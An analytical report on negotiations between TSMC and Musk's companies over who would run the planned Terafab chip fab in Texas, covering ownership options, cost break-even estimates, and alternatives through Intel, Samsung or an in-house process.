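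Since 2000 TSMC has kept operating control of every joint venture that makes logic chips at 28 nanometres or below. Its leading-edge fabs in Taiwan and Arizona have no outside shareholders. Wei's condition therefore fits TSMC's past practice, even if the company has never published it as a rule. TSMC should have more reason to keep control of Terafab than of Dresden, because it could use a much newer process in Texas, even under Taiwan's export limits.

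But a handful of cases can't show how firmly TSMC would hold to its practice under pressure. The partners in Kumamoto and Dresden wanted a nearby supply of chips and had little reason to dispute who ran the fab. No customer with Musk's money and its own site seems to have asked TSMC for operating control of a leading-edge fab before, so TSMC had never had to refuse one in public.

The cases are a weaker guide to ownership, because in nearly all of them the company with the most shares also controlled the fab. Acer's was an exception for only about a year. If SpaceX owned Terafab and TSMC ran it for decades, the arrangement would be new to TSMC, and it would need a contract to provide the security it normally gets from its shares.

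Musk could try to avoid the condition by asking to license an older process from TSMC. The company's recent licences suggest it might agree, but the most advanced logic process they cover is 40 nanometres, which is far too old for his AI processors.

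## What would Musk's companies gain and lose if TSMC ran the fab?

If TSMC ran the fab, Musk's companies could still get much of what they want from a captive supply, because a contract can reserve a fab's output for a buyer that doesn't run it. They would lose control of the process and the freedom to change the tools. They would also pay TSMC a profit on every chip, though they could easily waste more than that on defective chips if they ran the fab themselves.

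How much the loss matters depends on why Musk wants a fab. According to Wccftech's *Elon Musk Tells TSMC’s CEO That Terafab Wouldn’t Exist if the Foundry*, he told Wei in spring 2026 that there would be no Terafab if TSMC could keep up with his demand. By that account, volume is the main aim. SpaceX puts more weight on control in its *S-1/A*, where it tells investors that "the future of AI will be determined by the control of the physical stack", meaning chip factories, data centres and power. Musk had a reason to stress volume to a supplier, but his remark to Wei fits his earlier complaint about how slowly chipmakers expand.

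### What a contract can guarantee

Volume is the easiest part of a captive supply to get by contract. An offtake agreement can entitle Musk's companies to a fixed number of wafers a month for ten years, whoever runs the fab. SpaceX has apparently made little use of such agreements. The Star's *SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs* (2026) quotes the company telling investors that it had no long-term contracts with many of its direct chip suppliers. So some of its exposure to shortages may come from how it buys chips now, although suppliers may also have refused to sign long-term contracts.

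Growth is harder to guarantee because TSMC checks its customers' forecasts. According to 张, Wei said on the October call that TSMC had sent teams to check the construction and power supply of American data centres. A forecast of one terawatt a year would probably fail such a check today. If SpaceX owned the campus, it could put up the next building without TSMC's approval, but would still need TSMC to staff it. The contract could let SpaceX bring in another operator for any building that TSMC declined to run.

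The value of priority in a shortage depends on what the contract promises. If it promised Musk's companies a tenth of TSMC's total output, they would still be in a queue with Nvidia and Apple, and TSMC could give many explanations for a late delivery. They would avoid the queue if the contract promised them everything one fab made. TSMC might still move its best engineers or a scarce spare part to another fab, and a court could award SpaceX money for that but not chips. The contract could discourage this by charging TSMC more for each missing wafer than another customer would pay for it.

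SpaceX could pay close to cost for chips even if TSMC ran the fab, because the operator need not keep the profit. SpaceX could pay TSMC its actual costs plus a fee, or own shares in the fab and get part of the profit back as dividends. Paying costs plus a fee would give TSMC little reason to keep costs down, and SpaceX would need to audit the accounts. The larger obstacle is that TSMC can sell all the advanced chips it makes at full price, so it has no obvious reason to offer Musk a much lower one.

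Secrecy matters less to Musk's companies than to TSMC. TSMC and Samsung already make Tesla's newest AI chips, according to Wccftech, so TSMC already receives the designs Tesla would most want to protect. Chips for Starshield, the satellite network that SpaceX runs for the US government, might need vetted staff and a separate area, both of which TSMC could agree to in a contract.

### What only the operator can decide

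Musk's hope of developing chips faster depends only partly on his companies running the fab. In its application for school tax relief, attached to the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026), SpaceX repeated his argument that putting design and production on one campus would speed up development.

Most of that could work if TSMC ran the fab. TSMC plans a photomask shop inside its own Texas fab, so it has no objection to having one nearby. Foundries also charge extra for "hot lots", wafers that go to the front of the queue at every machine. SpaceX could reserve some each month for its experiments, and its designers could work next door and test the chips as soon as they came off the line.

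If TSMC ran the fab, Musk's engineers could not change the manufacturing process themselves. TSMC does adapt processes for its largest customers, and Nvidia's processors have used 4N, a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. But TSMC's engineers made those changes and decided which ones were safe. If Musk's engineers thought a thinner film would make their chips faster, they would have to ask TSMC to try it, and TSMC could refuse or take a year to decide.

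Musk would have to give up his plan to modify machines and build new ones wherever TSMC ran production, because anyone allowed to stop an etching machine, open it and fit new parts is running at least that part of the line. He might still be able to pursue the plan at Tesla's research fab in Austin and on the planned memory lines, where faster tools would be most useful, since both probably fall outside Wei's condition.

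In the tax application, SpaceX also listed a "domestically controlled semiconductor ecosystem" among its objectives. A fab in Texas run by TSMC would be domestic, but a Taiwanese company would control it. Domestic control probably matters less to Musk than volume, since SpaceX wrote the application to get tax relief from state officials. SpaceX also said in the application that it expected Terafab to get its process technology through partnerships with established chipmakers.

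### When a self-run fab is cheaper

TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that chips it sold for $100 had direct production costs of about $33.60. The margin fell 1.3 percentage points from the previous quarter because TSMC shipped more of its new 2-nanometre chips, which cost more to make at first, according to 张 and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

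Musk's companies could therefore be much less efficient than TSMC and still save money. Let g be TSMC's gross margin, w the cost of a wafer at the self-run fab divided by TSMC's cost, and r the self-run fab's yield divided by TSMC's yield. Chips that TSMC would sell for $100 would then cost Musk's companies:

100 × (1 − g) × w / r

Musk's companies would break even on running the fab themselves if each working chip cost them 1 / (1 − g) times what it costs TSMC, where g is TSMC's gross margin. At TSMC's present margin, that is about three times. If their wafers cost twice as much as TSMC's and the yield were the same, they would pay $67 for chips that TSMC sells for $100, saving a third. If their wafers cost 1.5 times as much and only half as many chips per wafer worked, they would pay just over $100, so running the fab would save them nothing.

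The result depends heavily on the size of the chip. Musk told analysts in October 2025 that Tesla's AI5 would fit in half a reticle. A full reticle, the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, is about 8.6 cm², so AI5 should be no larger than about 4.3 cm².

The table is based on the simple yield formula and on the assumptions that TSMC has a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre and that Musk's wafers are 1.5 times as expensive as TSMC's. The defect densities are illustrative. The two middle columns show the cost to Musk's companies of chips that TSMC would sell for $100.

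| Chip size | Cost at 0.2 defects per cm² | Cost at 0.5 defects per cm² | Defect density at which they break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | $56 | $75 | 0.79 |
| 4.3 cm² (upper limit for AI5) | $77 | $281 | 0.26 |
| 8 cm² | $112 | $1,236 | 0.19 |

Musk's companies could save money making small chips even in a fairly poor fab. To save money on the largest AI processors, they would need a defect density at most twice TSMC's, which few chipmakers have achieved at the leading edge. AI5 falls in between. Making it in their own fab would save money at twice TSMC's defect density but lose a great deal at five times.

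The Murphy formula, which predicts a higher yield, lowers the cost of the AI5-sized chip at the higher defect density from $281 to $197, which is still nearly twice TSMC's price.

A new operator would probably start near the bad end of this range and improve. Suppose a self-run fab made AI5-sized chips at 0.5 defects per square centimetre in its first year and 0.2 in every later year, with the same number of wafers each year. On the simple formula, the fab would need more than two of the better years to recover the first year's loss. If the bad period lasted three years, the savings would take nearly seven more years to cover the loss. Tesla would have moved on to another chip long before then.

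### What the margin leaves out

The threefold break-even overstates the case for a self-run fab, mainly because the 66.4% is an average across all of TSMC. That includes fabs whose tools TSMC finished paying for years ago, while everything at Terafab would be new. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of a 2-nanometre fab making about 20,000 wafers a month at roughly $25 billion. Over ten years that fab would produce 2.4 million wafers, so the building and tools would cost about $10,400 a wafer.

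Press reports have put TSMC's price for a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000. If staff, materials, power and maintenance added $5,000 a wafer, which is only a guess, TSMC's gross margin on the new fab would be about 49%. The break-even would fall from 3 to about 1.9. The cost of Musk's wafers would probably be closer to TSMC's than the table assumes, since both companies would buy new tools and hire in Texas. If his wafers cost 1.2 times as much as TSMC's, his yield could fall to about 62% of TSMC's before the saving disappeared. For a chip the size of AI5, that means a defect density of about 0.21.

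The gross margin also leaves out the return investors expect. A 10% return on $25 billion is $2.5 billion a year, or another $10,400 a wafer in the fab's early years. That brings the total cost to nearly $26,000 a wafer, so Musk's companies would save little even if they ran the fab as well as TSMC. If TSMC paid for the fab, SpaceX could spend the $25 billion on data centres or rockets.

TSMC's operating expenses, which include research, took another 7.8% of revenue in the third quarter, according to 张. If a self-run fab spent the same share, the original break-even would fall from 3 to 2.4. The share would be higher, though, because TSMC spread about $3.6 billion of these expenses over $46.7 billion of sales that quarter, while Musk's companies would have to develop a process for a single campus or pay royalties to use someone else's.

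The Texas location affects costs whether TSMC or Musk runs the fab. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points within a few years. Wei said on the October call that TSMC adjusts its prices based on where it makes a chip and which technology it uses (三立新聞網, *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*, 2026). A TSMC-run Terafab might therefore charge Musk more than $30,000 a wafer, which would make running his own fab more attractive, but he would have to pay Texas wages and building costs there too.

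A half-empty fab would be worse than any of this. Wccftech describes an early plan for a trial run at 3,000 wafers a month. If SpaceX had already installed tools for 20,000, the tool cost per wafer would be almost seven times what it would be at full output. TSMC could use the spare capacity for other customers' orders, but Musk plans to supply only his own companies.

The saving from running a fab is also smaller than the saving from designing the chip. Nvidia's gross margin has recently been about 75%, so a processor it sells for $100 costs it about $25. Even if TSMC's wafers made up a third of that $25, with memory, packaging and assembly making up the rest, TSMC's gross profit on them would be only about $5.50. SpaceX lists its own processors among its planned investments, according to The Star. If they performed as well as Nvidia's, SpaceX could avoid most of Nvidia's margin while still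 paying TSMC its full price.

Cost is therefore a weak reason for Musk to insist on running the fab, at least for large processors. He has a stronger reason if TSMC cannot supply enough chips at any price, because his companies would then have to choose between expensive chips and none.

### Four ways to divide the project

The table compares four ways Musk's companies and TSMC could divide the fab while leaving TSMC in charge of its own production. Only the sublease is a published proposal. Musk mentioned it in his post of 7 October.

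| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the tools | Who sees the recipe | Who gets the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC subleases part of the campus | SpaceX for the shell, TSMC for the tools | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC's customers, unless the lease reserves a share for Musk's companies |
| Joint venture operated by TSMC | Both, according to their shares | The venture | TSMC, with limited access for its partners | Mainly Musk's companies, by contract |
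| TSMC-owned fab with prepayment and an offtake agreement | TSMC, with some of Musk's money in advance | TSMC | TSMC | Musk's companies up to the agreed amount |
| Campus split between two operators | SpaceX for its own fab, either side for TSMC's | Each operator, or SpaceX for both | Each operator sees its own | Musk's companies from both, by contract in TSMC's case |

#### A sublease

A sublease might satisfy the positions Musk and Wei have stated so far, if Wei meant only that TSMC must run the capacity it uses. Musk could still say that he was running the fab, since TSMC would be a tenant in it.

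The benefit to Musk's companies is less clear. TSMC's budget for Brazos County, as Downing reports it, leaves $8.6 billion for everything except tools and equipment. Even if SpaceX provided all of that for a similar project at Terafab and charged 8% a year in rent, it would earn only about $690 million annually. Duprey reports that SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI computing in the second quarter of 2026 alone, so the rent would hardly matter.

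Musk needs the chips, and a lease doesn't entitle him to any. TSMC could fill the space with orders from Nvidia or Google, and SpaceX would then be the landlord of a fab that supplied its competitors. He could ask for a share of the output as a condition of the lease. In return, he could offer a finished shell at Terafab, which could save TSMC a year or more, since its Brazos County fab would not start production until 2031.

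Being a tenant would cause TSMC other problems. SpaceX plans to generate its own power on the campus, and even a brief outage can ruin the wafers in the machines. TSMC would want backup power that SpaceX could not switch off. SpaceX's tax relief might also need to be reviewed. The Texas Comptroller based its approval on an application from a SpaceX company, TeraFab AI, and the approval lapses if the final agreement departs from that application. The relief is worth about $130 million for the first phase in one of the two school districts, so it would not determine whether TSMC runs the fab.

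#### A joint venture

In a joint venture like the ones in Kumamoto and Dresden, TSMC would run the fab and Musk's companies would own part of it. This arrangement is fully consistent with what Wei said. It contradicts Musk's statement that "we will build and run the fab", but not the softer position in the DigiTimes report that Seyfferth summarises.

Owning shares in the venture would give Musk's companies back part of the profit on their chips. TSMC's operating margin, after research and other overheads, was 58.7% in the third quarter. If the venture earned the same margin and SpaceX owned 40% of it, SpaceX would be entitled to about $23 of profit before tax for every $100 it spent on the venture's chips, so those chips would in effect cost it $77. But a new fab would earn less than TSMC's average for the reasons already given, and SpaceX would have to put up 40% of the money to build it.

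Shares also carry votes on matters an operator doesn't normally decide alone, such as the budget and the next expansion. That would help with Musk's main complaint. If SpaceX held the majority, it could vote to build a second fab and offer to pay for it, although it could not make TSMC's engineers available. TSMC has accepted a minority stake in a few ventures, and Wei said ownership could go either way.

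TSMC and SpaceX would both be on the venture's board with conflicting interests, since TSMC would gain from a high royalty for its process and SpaceX from a low price for the chips. They would also have to agree on what to do when the fab could make more wafers than Musk's companies needed. TSMC would want to sell the extra wafers to other customers, as it does in Dresden, while Musk might rather leave the line idle than supply a rival.

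#### A TSMC-owned fab with an offtake agreement

Musk's companies could also let TSMC build, own and run a fab, and promise to buy what it made. TSMC would like this best because it would control the manufacturing process, the tools and the building, and would need no new kind of contract. If the fab stood in Grimes County, almost nothing in Musk's post would still hold. If it stood on TSMC's own site in Brazos County, both men could keep their word, because Terafab would remain a separate project.

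Musk's companies would have to commit to large purchases. If the fab made 20,000 wafers a month at $30,000 each, its only customer would pay $7.2 billion a year, or $72 billion over ten years. TSMC would probably insist on payment for most of that even if Musk's companies didn't want the chips. With a minimum of 85%, like the one WaferTech's partners accepted in 1996, they would owe about $6.1 billion a year even if demand for AI fell.

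SpaceX could afford this at its current rate of spending, but who would sign is uncertain. TechRadar points out that Terafab would lose a significant customer if Tesla left the project. TSMC would want either both companies to commit or SpaceX to guarantee the whole amount.

A prepayment would matter less to TSMC than to most suppliers. TSMC had about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, so it does not need Musk to finance a fab. It accepted prepayments from customers during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, but mainly as proof that they would take the capacity they had asked for. A prepayment from Musk would likewise show that his forecasts were serious, which may be the quickest way to make TSMC build faster.

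Musk might find places in the queue for machines more useful than cash in bargaining with TSMC. On the October call, TSMC's finance chief described equipment supply as tight. If SpaceX has already ordered tools that TSMC could use, it could trade those orders to TSMC for a larger share of the chips.

Of the four arrangements, this one gives Musk's companies the least control and requires the least from them. They would get volume and priority but no say over the process, no share of the profit and no fab of their own if the agreement ended. Samsung reportedly suggested a similar arrangement when the Terafab team asked it for help, offering Tesla more capacity at Samsung's Texas fab, according to TrendForce.

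#### A split campus

Musk's companies would keep the most by dividing the campus between a fab run by TSMC and one they ran themselves. They could rely on the first for chips while they learned to make their own in the second, where they would be free to change tools and recipes. The main difference from a sublease is that TSMC's fab would be there to supply them. This arrangement would satisfy a narrow reading of Wei's condition, and Musk could truthfully say that he was running one of the fabs.

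SpaceX's plans for the site make it fairly easy, on paper, to split production between TSMC and Musk's companies. SpaceX told the Texas Comptroller that the campus would have up to four phases, each able to make chips independently, and that it would decide after each phase whether to build the next. According to S&P Global's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin*, Musk had announced an earlier version of Terafab with one facility for Tesla's chips and another for SpaceX's. TSMC could make the chips for one company and leave the other's to Musk's companies.

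The first phase costs about $16.8 billion, which at the price of a modern 2-nanometre fab would pay for capacity of roughly 13,000 wafers a month. Splitting a fab that small between two operators would mean duplicating many of the tools, so it would make more sense to give each operator a whole phase. The difficulty is deciding who goes first, because the other would have to wait for a later phase. SpaceX plans to build the second phase between 2029 and 2031, according to its application to the Texas Comptroller, and to start on the fourth only in 2035, according to the Comptroller's letter on that phase.

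If TSMC ran the first phase, Musk's companies would wait until about 2031 for a large logic fab of their own, unless SpaceX brought the second phase forward. Tesla's engineers could use the time to gain experience in Austin. If Musk's companies ran the first phase, they would keep their independence but would have no TSMC-made chips from Terafab until 2031, when TSMC expects to start production in Brazos County anyway. In that case, TSMC would have much less reason to join Terafab.

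TSMC would also worry about having SpaceX next door. Engineers from the two fabs would eat in the same places and live in the same small towns, and SpaceX could offer TSMC's staff better-paid jobs a few hundred metres away. TSMC could ask SpaceX to agree not to hire its staff, although American courts don't always enforce such agreements. It would certainly ask for separate entrances and networks, and for suppliers to assign different staff to each fab.

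TSMC and Musk's companies could also divide the work by stage, with TSMC making the wafers and Musk's companies packaging them. According to an analysis reported by TrendForce, advanced packaging is Tesla's most likely way into the industry, since a shortage of packaging capacity is one of the limits on the supply of AI chips. Packaging staff handle finished wafers, so they need to know much less about how TSMC made them than fab staff do. Musk's engineers could redesign their own packaging factory and combine TSMC's processors with memory from any supplier. But TSMC would still decide how many wafers to make.

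## What could each side do without the other?

TSMC can do without Terafab more easily than Musk's companies can do without TSMC. It has more orders than it can fill and is already building its own fabs in the United States. Musk could turn to Intel or Samsung, or have his companies develop their own process, but none of these is likely to give him large numbers of leading-edge chips from Terafab by 2028. He can still refuse Wei's condition for a while, because TSMC would presumably keep selling his companies the chips it sells them now.

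### How short of chips is SpaceX?

SpaceX's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was $18.37 billion, including $15.83 billion for AI computing, according to Duprey. The AI spending was about six times the $2.56 billion in revenue that its AI business brought in that quarter. If the processors arrive late, much of the money spent on buildings and power earns nothing until they do.

Musk complained about SpaceX's very small share of Nvidia's processors for 2027 but gave no number, and a small percentage of Nvidia's output could still be a lot of computing. If Nvidia supplies 15 of the 20 gigawatts that Musk says the world now makes each year, a 5% share would be 0.75 gigawatts, not far below the one gigawatt in SpaceX's two current groups of data centres. A shortage of this kind would slow SpaceX's growth but wouldn't stop it from running its existing data centres.

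The shortage looks far worse if SpaceX's long-term projections are right. SpaceX and Tesla expect to need more than a terawatt of computing, which is more than the world's chipmakers plan to supply, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *馬斯克擴大晶片垂直整合* (2026). Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated that a terawatt a year would take 7 to 18 million additional wafers a month with current computing hardware. That would mean 140 to 360 new fabs and $5 trillion to $13 trillion in investment, according to 蔡's *馬斯克的晶片豪賭* (2026).

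Rasgon's estimate is 7 to 18 times the million wafers a month that Musk eventually wants Terafab to make. It is also 5 to 13 times TSMC's present output, if 蔡 is right that a million wafers would be about 70% of that output. Neither TSMC nor anyone else could supply a terawatt soon, so the choice of partner matters mainly for the first few gigawatts. Terafab's first phase might pay for roughly 13,000 wafers a month, which at Rasgon's ratio would provide between 0.7 and 1.9 gigawatts a year. SpaceX could therefore gain a good deal from a single working phase, even if Terafab never reaches a terawatt.

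*Is Intel About to Take Flight?* (McLeod, 2026) quotes Musk as saying, "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips." This leaves out the option of paying an existing chipmaker to build more capacity. But Musk has also given a reason to want that capacity in the United States, saying in September 2026 that he feared chips might one day not get out of Taiwan (三立新聞網, *馬斯克突點名台灣*, 2026). A fab in Texas would reduce that risk even if TSMC ran it, though the fab would still rely on TSMC's engineers in Taiwan for new processes and difficult faults.

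### Intel's unsettled role

Intel announced on 7 April 2026 that it was joining Terafab, but the public record does not establish that it would make the chips. Lapedus notes in *Intel Joins Elon Musk’s Fab Project* that the announcement contained few details. According to Zhang, SpaceX said in its filing only that it expects Intel to contribute expertise in chip design, manufacturing and packaging. The Next Web's *Intel joins Musk’s Terafab as foundry partner in $25B chip megaproject* (2026) goes much further, describing Intel as the primary foundry partner, which suggests that Intel would make the chips.

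Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told staff that month that the company would disclose the "scope and nature" of its work within weeks (Martin, 2026, *Intel Tells Staff It Will Disclose Scope Of Work With Elon Musk*). Six months later, Jay Goldberg, a chip analyst at Seaport Research Partners, still thought Intel's exact role was unclear, according to 财联社's *Terafab有望威胁到台积电？* (2026). Intel has apparently announced no funding, production capacity or licence for the project.

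According to SemiWiki, Musk said in April that Terafab would use 14A, Intel's next major node after 18A. Intel had earlier warned that it might abandon 14A if it could not find a large outside customer, but in July 2026 it committed to starting high-volume production in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). Cancellation is now much less likely, but Intel would be starting 14A in its own fabs in the same year that Musk wants volume production in Texas. Chipmakers normally get a new process working in one fab before they copy it to another, so a 14A line at Terafab would probably come later than 2028.

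Intel's progress with 18A is mixed. It has cut 18A's manufacturing costs by 40%, but its foundry business lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter and its programmes for outside customers were unfinished, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026). Tan said on the 29 October earnings call that he was "disappointed" that Intel had been unable to meet demand for its own processors. He partly blamed the yield and production time of Intel 3, an older process in volume use since 2024, according to *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026). A shortage of packaging materials and a fatal explosion at Intel's fab in Israel worsened the shortfall.

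Intel has little capacity to spare for Musk. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that the company cancelled fabs in three countries before running short of capacity. In August, Intel raised $20 billion from a share sale and is now spending it on more capacity, but it has strong reason to use that capacity for its own processors.

Intel could help without making wafers for Terafab. TechSoda's *Terafab Partnership* reports that Andrew Lu, a Taiwanese chip analyst, guessed that Intel would license its process to Musk's companies, because licence fees bring higher margins than manufacturing. A licence would suit Musk's wish to run the fab himself. Intel also needs a prominent outside customer, a motive that TSMC lacks. Tan said in October that Intel would continue working with Terafab, as 박 reports.

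Intel may accept the terms that Wei has ruled out, but Musk's staff would then be learning to run a fab on a process that Intel was still mastering. Goldberg thinks Intel's experienced people could speed the project up considerably, but he doubts that Musk would give Intel much control, which would limit how much that experience helped.

### Samsung and the Taylor fab

Samsung is already building up production for Tesla in Texas. In July 2025 it signed a contract worth about $16.5 billion that runs to the end of 2033. Musk revealed that Tesla was the customer and that Samsung's new fab in Taylor, near Austin, would make the AI6, the chip after AI5. He said the $16.5 billion was a minimum and actual output would probably be several times higher.

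The minimum under Samsung's contract averages about $2 billion a year. The whole contract is worth roughly what SpaceX spent on AI computing in one quarter, although that spending covers complete computers and the contract covers only chips. Samsung's Taylor fab could supply chips for Tesla's cars and robots, but the contract alone would not meet SpaceX's needs.

Musk also said that Samsung had agreed to let Tesla help improve the fab's efficiency, and that he would walk the production line himself. Samsung does not seem to have explained what this means in practice. Samsung would still run the fab, so even on Musk's account Tesla got only access and a chance to advise.

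Wei's condition does not strictly exclude the same concession, and TSMC allowed its partners something similar at WaferTech. But Musk would probably get less from TSMC today. Lu said that if TSMC paid for a fab and supplied the technology, it would be a TSMC fab. SpaceX and Tesla would be ordinary customers, and Musk could not enter and inspect it at will, according to Newtalk's *傳台積電攜手馬斯克赴德州建廠* (2026).

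About ten days before Musk launched Terafab, reports appeared that poor yields at Samsung had delayed the AI6, according to 陳 (2026) in *Elon Musk's Terafab計畫可行性評析*. 陳, a Taiwanese lawyer and harsh critic of the project, thinks the delay was one of the pressures behind it. If he is right, Musk has already found that access to a production line does not guarantee good chips.

Samsung could also help with memory, which would take most of Terafab's wafers. Lu thinks Terafab would need a memory licence from Samsung even if Intel supplied the logic process. Samsung has reason to refuse, because the memory shortage is making its chips extremely profitable and Terafab would take away a large buyer. It has more to gain from selling Tesla capacity at its Taylor fab, as it reportedly offered to do.

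### Developing a process alone

Musk's companies could try to develop their own process. The five to ten years that Focus Taiwan's analyst expected would end between 2031 and 2036, counting from Terafab's launch in March 2026. TSMC's experience supports at least the lower half of this range. In July, Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build capacity for it and reach high volume, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

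Rapidus started in 2022 and plans volume production in 2027, a similar span of five years. It had IBM's research and government money, so five years is probably optimistic for a company with neither. A licence for a finished process could save Musk's companies most of the development time, leaving mainly the years it takes to build a fab and raise its output. Bank of America analysts expect Terafab's first volume production in 2029 at the earliest, as 蔡 reports.

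Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it would be nearly impossible for even someone as clever as Musk to match TSMC. Huang knows TSMC well, but he also sells Musk processors that Terafab's chips could replace. According to 蔡, TSMC took more than thirty years to reach 2 nanometres and trained over 20,000 research engineers in that time.

Musk would not need 20,000 researchers for one process, and the United States has experienced fab engineers to hire. Intel alone cut tens of thousands of jobs in 2024 and 2025, though many of those people never worked in a fab. But hiring engineers individually would not give him a team that had worked together on the same process. In 2023, even TSMC delayed production at its first Arizona fab by about a year because it lacked skilled workers to install the tools, and it sent technicians from Taiwan.

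Lithography machines are a smaller obstacle for the first phase than for the full plan. If an EUV machine handles 120 wafers an hour for 80% of the month, it can make about 70,000 exposures a month. Assuming 20 exposures per logic wafer, also a round figure, the first phase's 13,000 wafers a month would need four machines. The full plan's 300,000 logic wafers a month would need about 86, and memory would need more. ASML sold only 44 EUV machines to all its customers in 2024.

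In March 2026, 陳 put the wait for a new EUV machine at 12 to 18 months. TSMC's pace in Arizona implies that SpaceX would need to start installing its machines by October 2027, so it would have had to order them between April and October 2026. Musk has not said directly whether it did.

Musk's record supports both sides. In 2024 his AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed its first 100,000 processors in a Memphis data centre in 122 days, far faster than is usual in the industry. But that project used finished processors from Nvidia, while a fab's operator has to get a manufacturing process working as well as fill a building with machines.

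Tesla's attempt to make its own battery cells is a closer comparison. In September 2020 it announced a new cell, with a new way of making the electrodes, and aimed to make 100 gigawatt-hours of cells a year by 2022. At the end of 2022 it was making enough for about 1,000 cars a week, or roughly 4 gigawatt-hours a year. Tesla kept improving the cells but still bought most of its batteries from established suppliers. Its own chip process could easily develop just as slowly, and Musk would still need TSMC or Samsung for years.

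The table compares Musk's routes to chips made in Texas.

| Route | Who runs the line | When it could produce in volume | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's 14A at Terafab | Not settled | Probably after Intel's own start in 2028 | New process, undefined role for Intel |
| Samsung's Taylor fab | Samsung, with advice from Tesla | Before Terafab, if yields are good enough | Yield and limited capacity |
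| A process of Musk's own | Musk's companies | 2031 to 2036, on the analyst's estimate | Staff, experience and time |
| TSMC at Terafab | TSMC | 2029 to 2031 at full output, on Wei's general figures | Agreement on who runs the fab |

### TSMC's position without Terafab

TSMC can expand in the United States without Musk. In July it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the addition would probably pay for at least four more fabs, counting packaging plants, but he gave no schedule because the pace depends on the market. The second Arizona fab should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, according to 张. TSMC's own Texas project in Brazos County would add capacity from 2031.

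TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion, up from $52–56 billion earlier in the year. Analysts on average expect about $75 billion in 2027, and the Swiss bank UBS expects as much as $90 billion. Terafab's first phase would cost roughly a quarter of what TSMC is spending this year, so TSMC doesn't need SpaceX's money.

TSMC doesn't depend on SpaceX's orders either. Most of SpaceX's spending on AI computing goes to Nvidia and other suppliers before any of it reaches TSMC. If SpaceX had spent the entire $15.83 billion on Nvidia processors, and TSMC's wafers made up a third of Nvidia's costs, TSMC would have received about $1.3 billion, or 3% of its second-quarter revenue. The real share was probably smaller, although Tesla's chips would add a little. TSMC could replace most of this revenue fairly quickly because other customers want the same capacity.

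Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he said it could dip before then. He has said he doesn't take customers' forecasts at face value. He joked in July that every customer tells him the truth, but the truths don't add up to the truth. If customers together ask for more chips than they will use, TSMC has good reason to build more slowly than they want.

### Why TSMC might still want a deal

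TSMC's main reason to join Terafab is that it can't build as fast as its American customers want. If SpaceX provided a finished shell, TSMC could perhaps open a Texas fab one or two years before its own in Brazos County.

SpaceX's place in the queue for tools may matter even more now, since TSMC's finance chief foresaw no bottlenecks in July but described supply as tight by October. But Terafab would not ease TSMC's shortage of experienced engineers.

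A deal could also reduce how much overseas fabs lower TSMC's gross margin. The building and tools make up about two-thirds of the cost of a 2-nanometre wafer, according to the earlier estimate. If SpaceX paid for them, TSMC would avoid the largest expense of another American fab, although SpaceX would expect a lower price for its chips.

SpaceX would also carry more of the risk. If demand for AI chips fell in 2030, SpaceX would bear most of the loss on a fab it owned, whereas TSMC would be left with the cost of any fab it had paid for itself. This may best explain why Wei is flexible about ownership, since TSMC has enough cash to own the fab but might prefer somebody else to take the risk. Duprey's account of the condition centres on margins and misses this point, although a fab's cost does depend a good deal on who runs it.

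TSMC may also want to keep Musk's orders away from Intel and Samsung. Goldberg said that in TSMC's place he would see Musk and Intel together as a serious threat, but would not fear Musk alone. Musk could become a large customer for Intel, and making more wafers would help Intel's engineers find and fix the faults in its 14A process. By joining Terafab, TSMC might take some of that work before Intel could learn from it.

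Wei played down the danger on a call in July, saying that a customer needs about five years to prepare a chip and the capacity for it with a new foundry. That delay protects TSMC for now, but it would also make a customer who moved to Intel slow to come back. Wei also said on the call that TSMC always considers competition when it plans capacity.

Wei doesn't treat every gain for Intel as a loss for TSMC, however. When an analyst asked about an Intel packaging technology that some customers want, Wei said he welcomed it, because TSMC's shortage of packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. More packaging from Intel would let TSMC sell more wafers, but a 14A line at Terafab would make the wafers itself.

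### Who can wait longer?

TSMC has the stronger position at present. If the talks fail, it will lose some possible capacity and perhaps strengthen Intel, but it will still sell every advanced wafer it can make. Musk will have a site in Texas and no proven process to use there. Delay would also hurt him more, because he wants volume production in 2028, while TSMC plans its own Texas fab for 2031.

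But Musk is under less pressure than his public statements suggest. His companies can keep buying from Nvidia, Samsung and TSMC, and SpaceX has committed little to Grimes County compared with the cost of the full plan. He could also build the shell first and choose a partner later. Most tools would suit either Intel's process or TSMC's, so early orders would not commit him to either. ASML's High-NA EUV machines, its newest and most expensive, may be an exception. Intel plans to use them for 14A, while TSMC does not expect to adopt them until 2030.

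Jon Peddie Research asked whether Terafab was a real plan to bring production in-house or an expensive bargaining chip in the competition for foundry capacity. Lu also raised the possibility in October that it was meant to put pressure on chipmakers, noting that Musk had turned first to Intel and then to TSMC, but he doubted that threats would move TSMC. The equipment orders and the Austin research fab suggest that Musk is serious about making chips, but they would also make any threat more credible, so they don't show which explanation is right.

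TSMC's expansion is weak evidence that the pressure worked. TSMC added $100 billion in Arizona four months after Musk launched Terafab, but many American customers were asking for capacity, and Wei cited their demand as the reason. The change in Wei's attitude to Terafab between June and October is better evidence.

### What would change the balance

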